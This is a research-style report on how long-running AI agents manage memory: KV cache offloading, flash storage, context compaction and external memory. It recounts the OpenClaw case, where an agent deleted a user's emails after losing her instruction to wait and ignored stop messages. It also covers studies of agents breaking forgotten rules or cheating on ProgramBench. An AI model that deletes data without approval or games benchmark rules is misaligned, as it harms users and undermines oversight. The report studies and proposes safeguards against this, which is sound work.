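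But the cache has to be back in HBM before the model starts generating text. Copying back the 61 gigabytes that Llama 3.1 needs for 119,000 tokens takes about a second, which is acceptable once per step. If the chip had to read the cache from ordinary memory during decode, it would need another second for every token. Offloading therefore helps a server keep more sessions open, but it doesn't help the server generate text for more of them at once.

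Quilici and colleagues report a test on DeepSeek V4 in which vLLM's developers compared two ways of handling old context that no longer fitted in HBM: offloading it to ordinary memory and recomputing it. Offloading produced 81.7% more output and cut the average time per request by 46.6%. Until then, vLLM could offload context only for models that store every layer's cache in the same format, which excluded many newer designs that mix several kinds of attention.

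The benefit of offloading depends on the amount of ordinary memory and on the software. Servers usually copy everything in the HBM cache to ordinary memory, so ordinary memory adds little unless it is considerably larger. Quilici and colleagues suggest 1.5 to 3 times the size. They also found that H200 servers became unreasonably slow when many users depended on offloading. For MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, the best Nvidia configurations all used offloading above 20 simultaneous sessions. The best AMD configurations never did, because the software on AMD chips copied the cache inefficiently, one piece at a time.

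Moving caches can also introduce errors. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang that put cache entries in the wrong positions when caches moved between machines that divided them up differently. The model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a text of 127,500 tokens, but found all 128 after the fault was corrected. A speed test would have missed the fault because it didn't slow the server.

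Ordinary memory is too small to hold the caches for all the sessions on a large service, so providers also use solid-state drives, but it is hard to read data from the drives fast enough. Many providers run prefill and decode on separate machines, and only the prefill machines read stored caches. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at DeepSeek, found that the storage connections of the prefill machines were saturated while those of the decode machines sat idle. Their system, DualPath, also loads caches through the decode machines and forwards them over the faster network that links the chips. This raised output by up to 1.87 times for batch work, and by an average of 1.96 times for live requests while still meeting response-time targets.

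Reading from storage may become a bigger problem with newer chips. Wu and colleagues calculate that the speed at which Nvidia's systems can move data, relative to their arithmetic speed, fell by a factor of 14.4 between the Ampere generation of 2020 and Blackwell. Models with smaller caches also help because there is less to load. DeepSeek V4's servers keep the merged entries on drives and can leave out the bulky unmerged ones. If they do, they recompute about the last 7,800 tokens to resume a session, which is under a tenth of the median input in AgentX.

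Elmeleegy describes a further tier, shared context storage, which Nvidia sells under the name CMX. Local drives belong to one server, but any server can read from the shared store, so a session can resume on a different machine. The shared store also lacks most of the protection against data loss that companies normally pay for, which is reasonable because a server can rebuild a KV cache from the text.

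All of these tiers let a provider keep more runs open, and they make it cheaper to pause a long run and resume it later. They don't extend a model's context window.

### Flash beside the processor

High-bandwidth flash could remove the need to copy caches back before decode. It uses the same kind of memory cells as a solid-state drive, but in stacks beside the processor, like HBM. Yang and colleagues assume about 550 gigabytes per stack, compared with 26 for HBM, and a read speed of 1.6 terabytes per second. At that speed, the processor could read the cache directly from flash as it generates text. The technology is still in development, so their results come from simulation.

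Its weakness is that flash wears out. Each cell survives a limited number of writes, so the lifetime of a stack is

lifetime = capacity × writes per cell / rate of writing

Yang and colleagues also include a small correction for extra writes inside the device. With 100,000 writes per cell, a stack lasts for its five-year warranty only if the server writes less than 0.34 gigabytes per second to it. Agents constantly produce new cache entries, and if the server fills HBM first and sends the overflow to flash, the flash can wear out in as little as 2.2 years. A worn-out stack can't be replaced separately because it is in the same package as the processor.

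The scaffold discards old reasoning and helper agents' histories at predictable points, so the serving program can often identify short-lived entries in advance. Lachesis, the system that Yang and colleagues propose, puts those entries in HBM, where writing causes no wear, and sends longer-lived ones to flash. In the simulations, this made the flash last 1.14 to 4.17 times as long. A server with eight B200 chips produced 7.6 to 9.2 times as much output as the better of two servers without flash, one with HBM alone and one that added ordinary memory.

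Those gains depend on accepting slower output. Yang and colleagues allowed each token to take up to nine times as long as on a reference server, which suits agents that work unattended for hours but not a person waiting for a reply. The flash would again mainly affect the number of runs. A single stack could hold a million-token history even for Llama 3.1, and a model like DeepSeek V4 would reach the end of its context window long before one session filled the flash.

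### Nvidia's 30-fold comparison

In November 2026, Nvidia compared two of its chip generations to argue that using memory better matters more than having more of it. Elmeleegy writes that HBM per chip rose by roughly 3% from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin, while agent output per dollar on AgentX rose by as much as 30 times.

This figure is the vendor's own claim, although the benchmark is SemiAnalysis'. Quilici and colleagues published their AgentX results in August, before SemiAnalysis had tested Rubin, so those results can't confirm it. They do show that large gains are possible without a matching increase in memory. On Qwen3.5, the B300 produced 12 times as much output per dollar as the H100, with 3.6 times the HBM. Software alone can also increase output. One change to how SGLang alternates between prefill and decode raised it by 141% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the median wait for the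 first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

The words "as much as" call for caution because the ratio between two systems depends heavily on how fast each user's text has to arrive. In the same results, Nvidia's chips beat AMD's by more than 20 times on Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user, while the two companies were close on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 30-fold gain may have been measured at a speed the older system could barely reach, and the typical gain is probably smaller. Rubin also has faster memory, new processors and new links between chips, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using memory better.

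Elmeleegy argues more broadly that extra HBM eventually stops being useful because the chip can't read it quickly enough to keep every user's responses fast. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, capacity was the limit instead. With HBM alone, their server ran out of space when each token took only 21–25% of the time they allowed. The disagreement is mostly about how fast responses need to be. When a programmer is watching every step, bandwidth runs out first and more capacity adds little, but an operator running agents overnight can accept slower responses and use the extra capacity to run more agents at once.

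## What does an agent lose when its history is summarised?

Cheaper storage doesn't extend the context window, so an agent that fills its window has to rely on compaction. The model usually writes a summary of its history and continues from that. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, but a single run can go on indefinitely in a window of fixed size. Compaction also frees memory. Replacing 160,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary would shrink Llama 3.1 405B's cache from about 83 gigabytes to under 3.

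### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe a routine that most coding agents share, with small differences:

1. After each step, the scaffold compares the length of the history with a threshold, usually 90–95% of the context window.
2. Once the history passes the threshold, the scaffold asks the model to summarise the work so far.
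3. The scaffold discards the history and builds a new prompt from the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), the summary and a request to continue. Some scaffolds also keep the latest steps or the user's original request word for word.
4. The agent carries on from there. The files it has edited are still on disk, but it no longer knows how or why it edited them unless the summary covers this.

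*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the request that Codex uses to summarise an agent's history. The request asks for progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps and any data needed to continue, and describes the summary as a handoff to another language model. That description fits even when the same model continues, because the model has no other information about the work. The request comes at the end of the existing history, so the server can use the stored KV cache while the model writes the summary. The server then has to run prefill on the new, much shorter prompt.

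Better wording can't remove two of the limits that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. The model writes the summary before it knows what it will need later, and each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can drop more details but can't restore any. If a warning from the first hour of a run turns out to matter in the fifth, every summary in between has to include it, even though nothing in that time suggests that it is important.

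Many scaffolds clear old tool results as well as summarising. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the scaffold keeps about the latest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a placeholder, but leaves the commands in place. The agent can see that it opened a file, but has to reopen it to see the contents. Clearing also forces the server to recompute part of the KV cache, which may be why the scaffold clears results only when doing so would free at least 20,000 tokens.

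A scaffold can also save the full history to a file before summarising it and give the model the file's location. The agent can then recover details missing from the summary, but it has to identify when it needs to look. An operator can save money by having a smaller model write the summary, but that model can't use the existing cache and has to read the whole history from scratch, which reduces the saving.

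### How often the agent can still finish

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's performance suffers when its history is summarised partway through a task. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 coding tasks and 25 office tasks. They took one successful run of each, stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had a model summarise the history in 10% of its original length. The agent then received the original task and the summary, and continued from the same point with the same files. They tested twelve models as summarisers, but kept the agent doing the work the same for each type of task.

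The agent now succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.0% with the worst summariser to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5.

Cutting the history later made searches harder and coding easier. To find out why, Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue without a summary. In coding, they tried removing both the summary and the files the agent had edited.

| Success rate when the cut comes | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through |
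| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Coding, with a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Coding, edited files but no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, neither | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

In a search task, the agent's only progress is what it has read, so the later its history is cut, the more the summary has to include. In coding, much of the progress is saved in the files, so an agent whose history was cut three quarters of the way through still finished 71.9% of the tasks without a summary. When the history was cut early, the summary made no real difference.

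Chen and colleagues also had a model compare each history with its summaries. The summaries preserved about 69% of the items the agent needed, omitted 25% and misstated 6%. Among failed runs, those whose summary lacked an important fact were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Errors could also make an agent stop too soon. The summary presented a guess as a settled conclusion in 57% of the runs that failed before using up their actions, compared with 46% of the runs that used them all.

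The 56.7% figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the agent could take only as many actions after the cut as the original run had needed. More than 91% of failures came from running out of actions. In the last row of the table, an agent starting again from nothing after the earliest cut had three quarters of the original number of actions and finished only 48.5% of tasks it had previously solved every time. Even an agent with its full history would sometimes fail under this rule by taking a longer route than the original run.

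The histories were also short. A full coding run averaged 8,800 tokens, and the earliest cut reduced about 2,300 tokens to 230, which no real scaffold would do. It is less clear that using short histories exaggerates the loss. The office tasks had the most realistic histories, averaging 123,000 tokens, and the agent finished only about 32% of them, though there were just 25 tasks.

### Longer runs with more time

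Salle and colleagues tested runs of more realistic length, with time limits of 6 to 10 hours. They used three sets of tasks: PaperBench, where the agent reproduces the results of a research paper; ProgramBench, where it rebuilds a program it can run but whose code it can't read; and PostTrainBench, where it trains a small language model. They kept the same scaffold, the open-source program OpenCode, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

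Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows, each scored about the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest, so the 13 extra summaries did not measurably lower its score. The PaperBench score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, fell from about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above to 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score hardly changed, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

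These averages could have missed a modest effect, because Salle and colleagues used only three papers from PaperBench and two programs from ProgramBench, with two runs for each setting. The drop for GPT-5.3-Codex is large enough to take seriously, and the number of compactions doesn't fully explain it. Its scores declined from about 8 compactions onwards, while GPT-5.4's held up even after 16 or more. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have had more practice in training at continuing from one.

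None of the variants beat a plain summary. The table gives the effect of each on PaperBench scores at the 160,000-token threshold.

| Variant | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing old tool results | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Saving the full history to disk | no clear change | no clear change | 0.38 to about 0.24 |
| Removing older reasoning first | no clear change | 0.59 to 0.43 | no clear change |
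| Summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | no clear change | 0.59 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.18 |

Surprisingly, saving everything to disk didn't help, even though it gave the agent more information. This suggests that the agents either could easily recover the lost facts in other ways or didn't know the facts were missing. The smaller model worked well only for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from the same company, so an operator can't assume that a small summariser that works for one model will work for another.

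### Why the two studies disagree

Time explains much of the difference. An agent that has forgotten a fact can often look it up again or redo a step. In CompAct-Bench, this used up actions the agent couldn't spare, while an agent with ten hours had time to do so.

The tasks also differed. All three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks leave progress in files, as do CompAct-Bench's coding tasks when the cut comes late, where the agent succeeded 86.1% of the time. None of the three resembles CompAct-Bench's web searches, where success fell to 34.6% after a late cut. Scoring matters too, because Salle and colleagues gave partial credit and Chen and colleagues did not. CompAct-Bench should have been easier in one respect, because its agents kept the original task word for word, while OpenCode's agents had to rely on the summary for the task as well.

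The results suggest that for recent models, compaction mostly makes an agent repeat work. The agent fails when it has no time to do so, or when the lost information exists nowhere else. Salle and colleagues cite an extreme case in which an agent built on GPT-5 and using compaction scored 70.5 on a set of research questions and 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on almost every line of the input. Most software projects are more like the research questions, so a full context window limits long programming runs less than it might seem.

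### Which instructions disappear

Benchmark scores don't show whether a summary has kept the rules on what an agent must not do. To prevent cheating, ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or submitting something derived from the original or wrapped around it. These rules appear only in the user's first message, so once OpenCode discards that message, the agent keeps them only if every later summary repeats them. OpenCode's summary prompt includes an explicit instruction to record constraints that should persist.

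Salle and colleagues found that, on average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. But part of the increase is probably due to the changing mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the fewest rules and compacted less often than the GPT models at the lower thresholds, so the later averages come mostly from the GPT models.

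| Model | Average number of rules missing from a summary | Summaries missing all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

A model counted the rules kept in each summary, and a person who checked 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with its counts. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a rule that the person couldn't find in the summary, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

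Real users' instructions survived better. Salle and colleagues studied 44 recorded sessions of programmers working with Claude Code, in which users stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of requests for features, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch. With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the pattern was the same.

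The likely reason is that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without remembering a prohibition. The agent can also recover a lost feature request in other ways, such as finding the feature half-built in the code, but a file that the user wanted left alone looks like any other file.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted standing instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether these survived compaction. The methods kept 17% of the instructions on average, but that average includes two methods that deleted text without writing a summary and kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept 98% of the instructions in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. Of the five types of instruction tested, those about how to work survived least often.

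With 10,000 tokens of tool use, the best summarisers kept roughly 90% of the instructions, and the share fell steadily as the history grew. They usually kept more of the instructions near the end than of those at the start, where users tend to set out their rules. Labelling a rule as important helped, but not enough. With one summariser, it raised the share of rules kept from 9% to 22%.

The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from differences in both the instructions and the models. Wang and colleagues added most of their instructions to existing, unrelated conversations, and most of their summarisers were fairly small open-weight models. In the Claude Code sessions, many of the constraints described what the agent was building. Artificial instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports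 and feature requests, no method kept more than 28.6%. For a leading model in ordinary use, the figure from the Claude Code sessions is probably the better guide.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's posts, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

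The agent then began deleting email. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", and had to run to the computer to shut it down. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the instruction had existed only in the chat. Afterwards the agent saved the instruction in a memory file that survives compaction.

*Incident 1542* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, notes that the explanation rests on Yue's own account. The extent of the damage is also unclear. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while a conference speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

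Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored the messages that arrived after the summary. Commenters cited by Tom's Hardware said OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command to halt. Yue's messages all contained other words, so the program may have passed them to the model as ordinary text.

### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and OpenClaw's summary format, which has a heading for constraints. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, and the same instruction to wait. Before compaction, it deleted no emails in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions when a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not approve any deletions.

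The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the instruction (8%). In one case the summary also changed the task, from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. The 100 sessions came from 20 starting points, each continued with five different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent trials.

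*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the missing rule itself is responsible. Chen gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what it forbade. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of cases, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%.

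Chen then edited the summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never did so after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Chen also paired different summarisers with different agents and found that violations depended mainly on which model wrote the summary.

Compaction raised violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of widely shared norms, such as not revealing a secret key, by only 6 points, because models tend to follow those norms anyway. Training can teach a model not to leak passwords, but not that a particular company wants status reports kept out of email.

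Salle and colleagues' evidence is more mixed. They write that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first compaction, so forgetting can't explain why agents start to cheat. But their more detailed analysis shows that this holds for only one of the three models. Among runs that broke a rule, 10 of 12 with Claude Opus 4.6 did so before any compaction, compared with 1 of 11 with GPT-5.4 and none of 10 with GPT-5.3-Codex. In most of the other runs, the agent broke the rule after a summary had omitted it.

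That timing could still be a coincidence, because the GPT models' summaries omitted most rules nearly all the time. Salle and colleagues therefore took every compaction in runs where the agent had not yet broken a rule, and counted how often it broke each rule before the next compaction. Agents broke rules missing from the summary in 0.6% of cases (23 of 3,940) and surviving rules in 0.3% (3 of 1,040). Among constraints that became relevant again in the Claude Code sessions, agents violated 29% of the missing ones and 19% of the surviving ones. Both differences suggest that forgetting causes violations, but each could easily be due to chance.

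The studies' results are more consistent than they appear. Chen asked for the forbidden act outright, and in Wang and colleagues' test, deleting emails was the obvious next step. In ProgramBench, the agent had to think of cheating itself, and it usually just kept programming. Losing a rule therefore seems to matter most when the rest of the task leads the agent towards breaking it. For an agent tidying an inbox, for example, deleting emails looks like part of the job once the instruction to wait is gone.

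### Training models to write better summaries

The choice of summariser strongly affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, try to fix software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark while different models wrote its summaries. It solved 49.0% of the tasks with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best.

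They then used reinforcement learning to train models on the work and the summaries together. The model attempts a task, and training makes its choices more likely if the attempt succeeds. A summary earns credit only if the finished work is correct, so the model learns which details turn out to be useful.

The difficulty is sharing out that credit. Compaction splits a run into segments, and training handles each segment separately, as if the final result came straight after it. A choice in the first segment would then get too much credit for a success that came much later. Li and colleagues correct for this as follows:

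adjusted credit = (γλ)ᴺ × credit within the segment

N is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments, and γ and λ control how quickly credit fades with distance. In the experiments, γ is 1 and λ is slightly below 1, so a segment followed by a lot of further work gets less credit. The larger of the two models solved 66.4% of the SWE-bench tasks with this correction and 63.0% without it.

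The table compares the models before and after training, with compaction in use both times. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks on the command line.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.5% to 56.0% | 13.5% to 20.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 59.8% to 66.4% | 21.3% to 26.2% |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench came from practice at working from summaries. When Li and colleagues left the summaries themselves out of the training, the models' scores on that benchmark fell by only 1.5 to 1.9 points. Training on the summaries mattered more on Terminal-Bench, where leaving them out lowered scores by 4.5 to 7.8 points.

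GLM-4.5-Air with an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions also scored higher on SWE-bench (66.4%) than a version trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no compaction (64.0%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because four 80,000-token windows hold twice as much text in total as one 160,000-token window. Still, good summaries can apparently make up for a smaller window. Z.ai, the Chinese company where some of the researchers were interns, used the method to train its much larger GLM-5.2.

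This training rewards only success at the task, so the model gets no reward for including a rule in its summary if the rule doesn't affect whether the code passes its tests. The trained model did write longer summaries, which might happen to include more rules, but it could also learn to omit them more reliably. A developer who wants summaries to preserve rules would probably have to reward that directly.

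### Keeping rules outside the summary

The easiest remedy is to give the summariser a firmer instruction. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling it to preserve every lasting constraint, more constraints survived, but in long chat histories fewer than 40% did. Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave, which *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines. One of its test prompts has the agent list every approval it requested with the exact answer it received, which should make it harder to mistake a suggestion for permission.

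Agents follow standing instructions more reliably when a separate process records them, instead of the summariser. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing instructions into a list, which the scaffold added to the end of the summary after compaction. The list captured 90–95% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, the agent chose the one that followed the instruction 93–96% of the time. With the summary alone, it did so about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The small model needed at most 13 seconds of processing for a history of 100,000 tokens.

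Chen tested a similar method that puts the rule back after every compaction. It used about 47 extra tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero across all seven models. Rules in the system prompt did not need to be restored, because scaffolds usually keep the system prompt intact. A user can get some of the same protection by putting standing rules in a file that the scaffold always loads, as OpenClaw did after the deletions.

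An agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. The summary described deleting emails as the task, which may have conflicted with the rule. Instructions also change, and a list that is only added to could still include "don't delete anything yet" after the user has said to go ahead.

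### Permission checks in software

A scaffold can also enforce a rule itself, so the rule holds even if the model forgets it. If the tool for deleting emails works only after the user clicks a button, a bad summary can at most lead to an unwanted request. The case for such checks rests more on this reasoning than on experiments with compaction, but the ProgramBench results offer some support. In all 26 violations that Salle and colleagues counted after compactions, the agent broke the ban on using the internet, and cutting off its network access would have prevented them.

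The check has to be separate from the agent's history. Chen notes that many systems for enforcing rules assume the rule is still present when the agent acts. If the scaffold relies on the model to judge whether an action is allowed, and the model has only a summary that omits the rule, the check fails.

Software can also enforce only what it can recognise. It can block an email to an outside address or a change to a protected folder, but it can't easily tell whether an agent has worked carefully or paused for review at the right moment. Instructions about those things still have to be kept in the summary or restated. Approval buttons have a further drawback for long runs, since an agent that needs permission overnight must wait for someone to wake up or do without it.

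## Can files, databases and teams of agents replace a longer context?

An agent can supplement its summaries with external memory, which means storing information outside its context window and reading back only what it needs. A file or database can hold far more text than any context window, and it takes up no HBM until the agent reads from it. Finding the right text at the right moment is difficult. Developers can also divide a task among several agents so that none has to hold the whole history.

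### Notes in plain files

The simplest external memory is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a scaffold that builds a large program over many sessions, each starting with an empty context. The opening session only prepares the project. According to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), it creates a list of features with a flag for whether each one passes its tests, a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository, which records every change to the code. Each later session then follows the same routine:

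1. The agent reads the progress file and the Git history to find out how far the work has got.
2. It works on one unfinished feature.
3. It saves its changes and updates the notes for the next session.

The scaffold specifies which files the agent should read, so the agent doesn't have to search for anything. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and one data file.

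Restarting an agent with a fresh context can also solve a problem that summaries don't. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as its context filled, even with compaction, which summarizes earlier context. Restarting it with a handoff file fixed this. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Anthropic went back to one long session with compaction. Part of the benefit of restarting therefore came from correcting a flaw in one model.

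### Searching a database

When an agent has too many notes to read in full, it needs a way to search them. In the usual method, called retrieval, a small model converts each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers. The system converts the agent's question in the same way and adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the prompt.

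Memory designs differ mainly in what they store. *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes Mem0, which extracts facts from a conversation and has the model decide whether to add, change or delete a stored fact. A-Mem writes short notes with tags and keywords. Mem0 should handle changing facts better, since a system that only adds notes would keep both the old and new versions.

Similarity is an unreliable guide to relevance. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, tested a system that searched its own earlier reasoning. On one set of questions, it found a match 16% of the time. That fell to 7% after they removed the instructions that every question shared, so more than half of the original matches had come from boilerplate.

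### Moving text in and out of the context

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, gave the model itself control over what its context contains. They borrowed the idea from virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between a computer's memory and its disk so that programs can use more than the memory holds. GPT-4's window was then only about 8,000 tokens. MemGPT divides the window into fixed instructions, a block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. It works as follows:

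1. The program saves every message to a database.
2. When the window is about 70% full, the program warns the model, which can copy important facts into the editable block or an archive.
3. When the window is full, the program removes about half a window of old messages and adds them to a running summary.
4. The model can search the database and the archive at any time, and the program puts the messages it finds back into the queue.

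MemGPT combines compaction with a way to recover the original text. Packer and colleagues tested it with questions about details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had a summary of the conversations and 92.5% when it could search them with MemGPT.

Each question referred to a particular earlier topic, which gave the model something to search for. In a long task, there may be nothing to prompt a search. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness" and notes that it produces no error message, only a slightly worse result. Memory blindness may be why saving the full history to disk did not help the coding agents in Salle and colleagues' tests.

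MemGPT has since become a commercial platform, Letta. Later designs group memories in different ways. HiAgent, for example, organises them by subgoal, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

### Treating a long input as data

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input outside the model's context, as a variable in a Python session. Their program tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it. The model then writes code to examine it. The code might cut the text into a thousand pieces, send each piece with a question to a fresh copy of the model, and store the answers in another variable. The main model sees only a short extract of whatever the code prints, so its context stays small however long the input is.

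The table shows scores out of 100 with GPT-5 on three kinds of task. The research questions come with 1,000 documents, only a few of which matter. In the labelling task, the model must categorise nearly every line and combine the results. In the pairs task, OOLONG-Pairs, it must compare nearly every line with every other.

| Method | Research questions (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
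| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole input in the context | 0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive program, but no calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the research questions, an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did as well as any other method. Finding a few relevant documents among a thousand doesn't require a long context.

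On the pairs task, by contrast, a larger window wouldn't have helped. The input would fit into GPT-5's 272,000-token window eight times over, yet GPT-5 scored 0.1 with all of it in context, so lost details can't explain why the summarising agent also scored 0.1. The task is hard because it requires so many comparisons. A list of 1,000 entries contains about 500,000 pairs, far too many for a model to work through in one go. A recursive model can label each entry separately and have ordinary code compare the labels.

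The pairs task had only 20 questions, and weaker models gained less. Qwen3-Coder scored 23.1 on pairs with one level of calls. On labelling, it scored 26.0 with two levels, compared with 36.0 when the whole input was in its context. It often wrote faulty code, and each extra level gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, also describes redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use. In the original tests, the median recursive run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer made the average cost higher.

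### Dividing the work among agents

A helper agent, or sub-agent, starts with a fresh context. It might read 100,000 tokens of code and return a 300-token answer, so the main agent's history grows by only a few hundred tokens.

Retrieval doesn't limit memory in the same way. Son and colleagues compared three ways of answering questions and recorded the largest KV cache that any single call to the model needed. (A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.)

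| Method | Largest KV cache |
| --- | --- |
| One call, no documents | 35.5 MiB |
| Retrieved documents, all in one call | 35.3 MiB |
| Work split among several agents | 14.3 MiB |

Retrieval selects which passages the model reads, but those passages and the model's reasoning about them all go into the same context. When agents split the work, each one receives only short results from the others. The multi-agent system was about as accurate as retrieval, but it made more calls, so its caches added up to about 1.6 times as much data.

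These contexts are very short. At the study's 10,240 bytes per token, 14.3 MiB is about 1,500 tokens and 35.5 MiB is about 3,600, so the exact ratio may not hold for a coding agent with 100,000 tokens. The study also didn't test a model that reads every available document in one call, which would use much more memory than retrieval.

Son and colleagues also tested a database that saved the system's reasoning from earlier questions for use in later ones. The database added 0.368 MiB to the largest cache, or about 2%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to 4.6, so the true effect could be zero.

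The test had little chance of finding a benefit. Each question came with its own evidence, so earlier answers were rarely relevant. The researchers also had to empty the store before each run so that the system would not find its own previous answers to the same questions. In the six test sets they checked, the store had anything to return for only 24% of questions.

Their earlier attempts are a reason for caution about other claims for agent memory. In one comparison, the store appeared to raise accuracy by 37 points because they had corrected how the program read the model's answers in only one of the two versions. With the same correction in both, the gain was 1 point. A fair test of memory would need tasks in which earlier work matters later, such as a software project that lasts for weeks.

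### Agents that work for days or weeks

Projects of that length exist, although the evidence comes mostly from developers' own accounts. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described running hundreds of agents on a single project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents built a web browser in about a week, writing over a million lines of code. At roughly ten tokens per line, the code alone would fill a million-token window ten times.

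No single agent needed to hold the whole project in its context. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents each completed one task and saved the result. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue, and the next cycle began with fresh contexts. The code served as shared memory, since a new agent could read the relevant part and carry on. A separate project to convert Cursor's own code from one framework to another took more than three weeks. The converted code passed the early automated checks but still needed careful human review.

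*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a more modest arrangement. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude Code session that fixes faults and adds features across eight projects. The arrangement has lasted five months, but it needs very little context because each session is short and Holloran reviews and merges the changes before the next one starts from the updated code.

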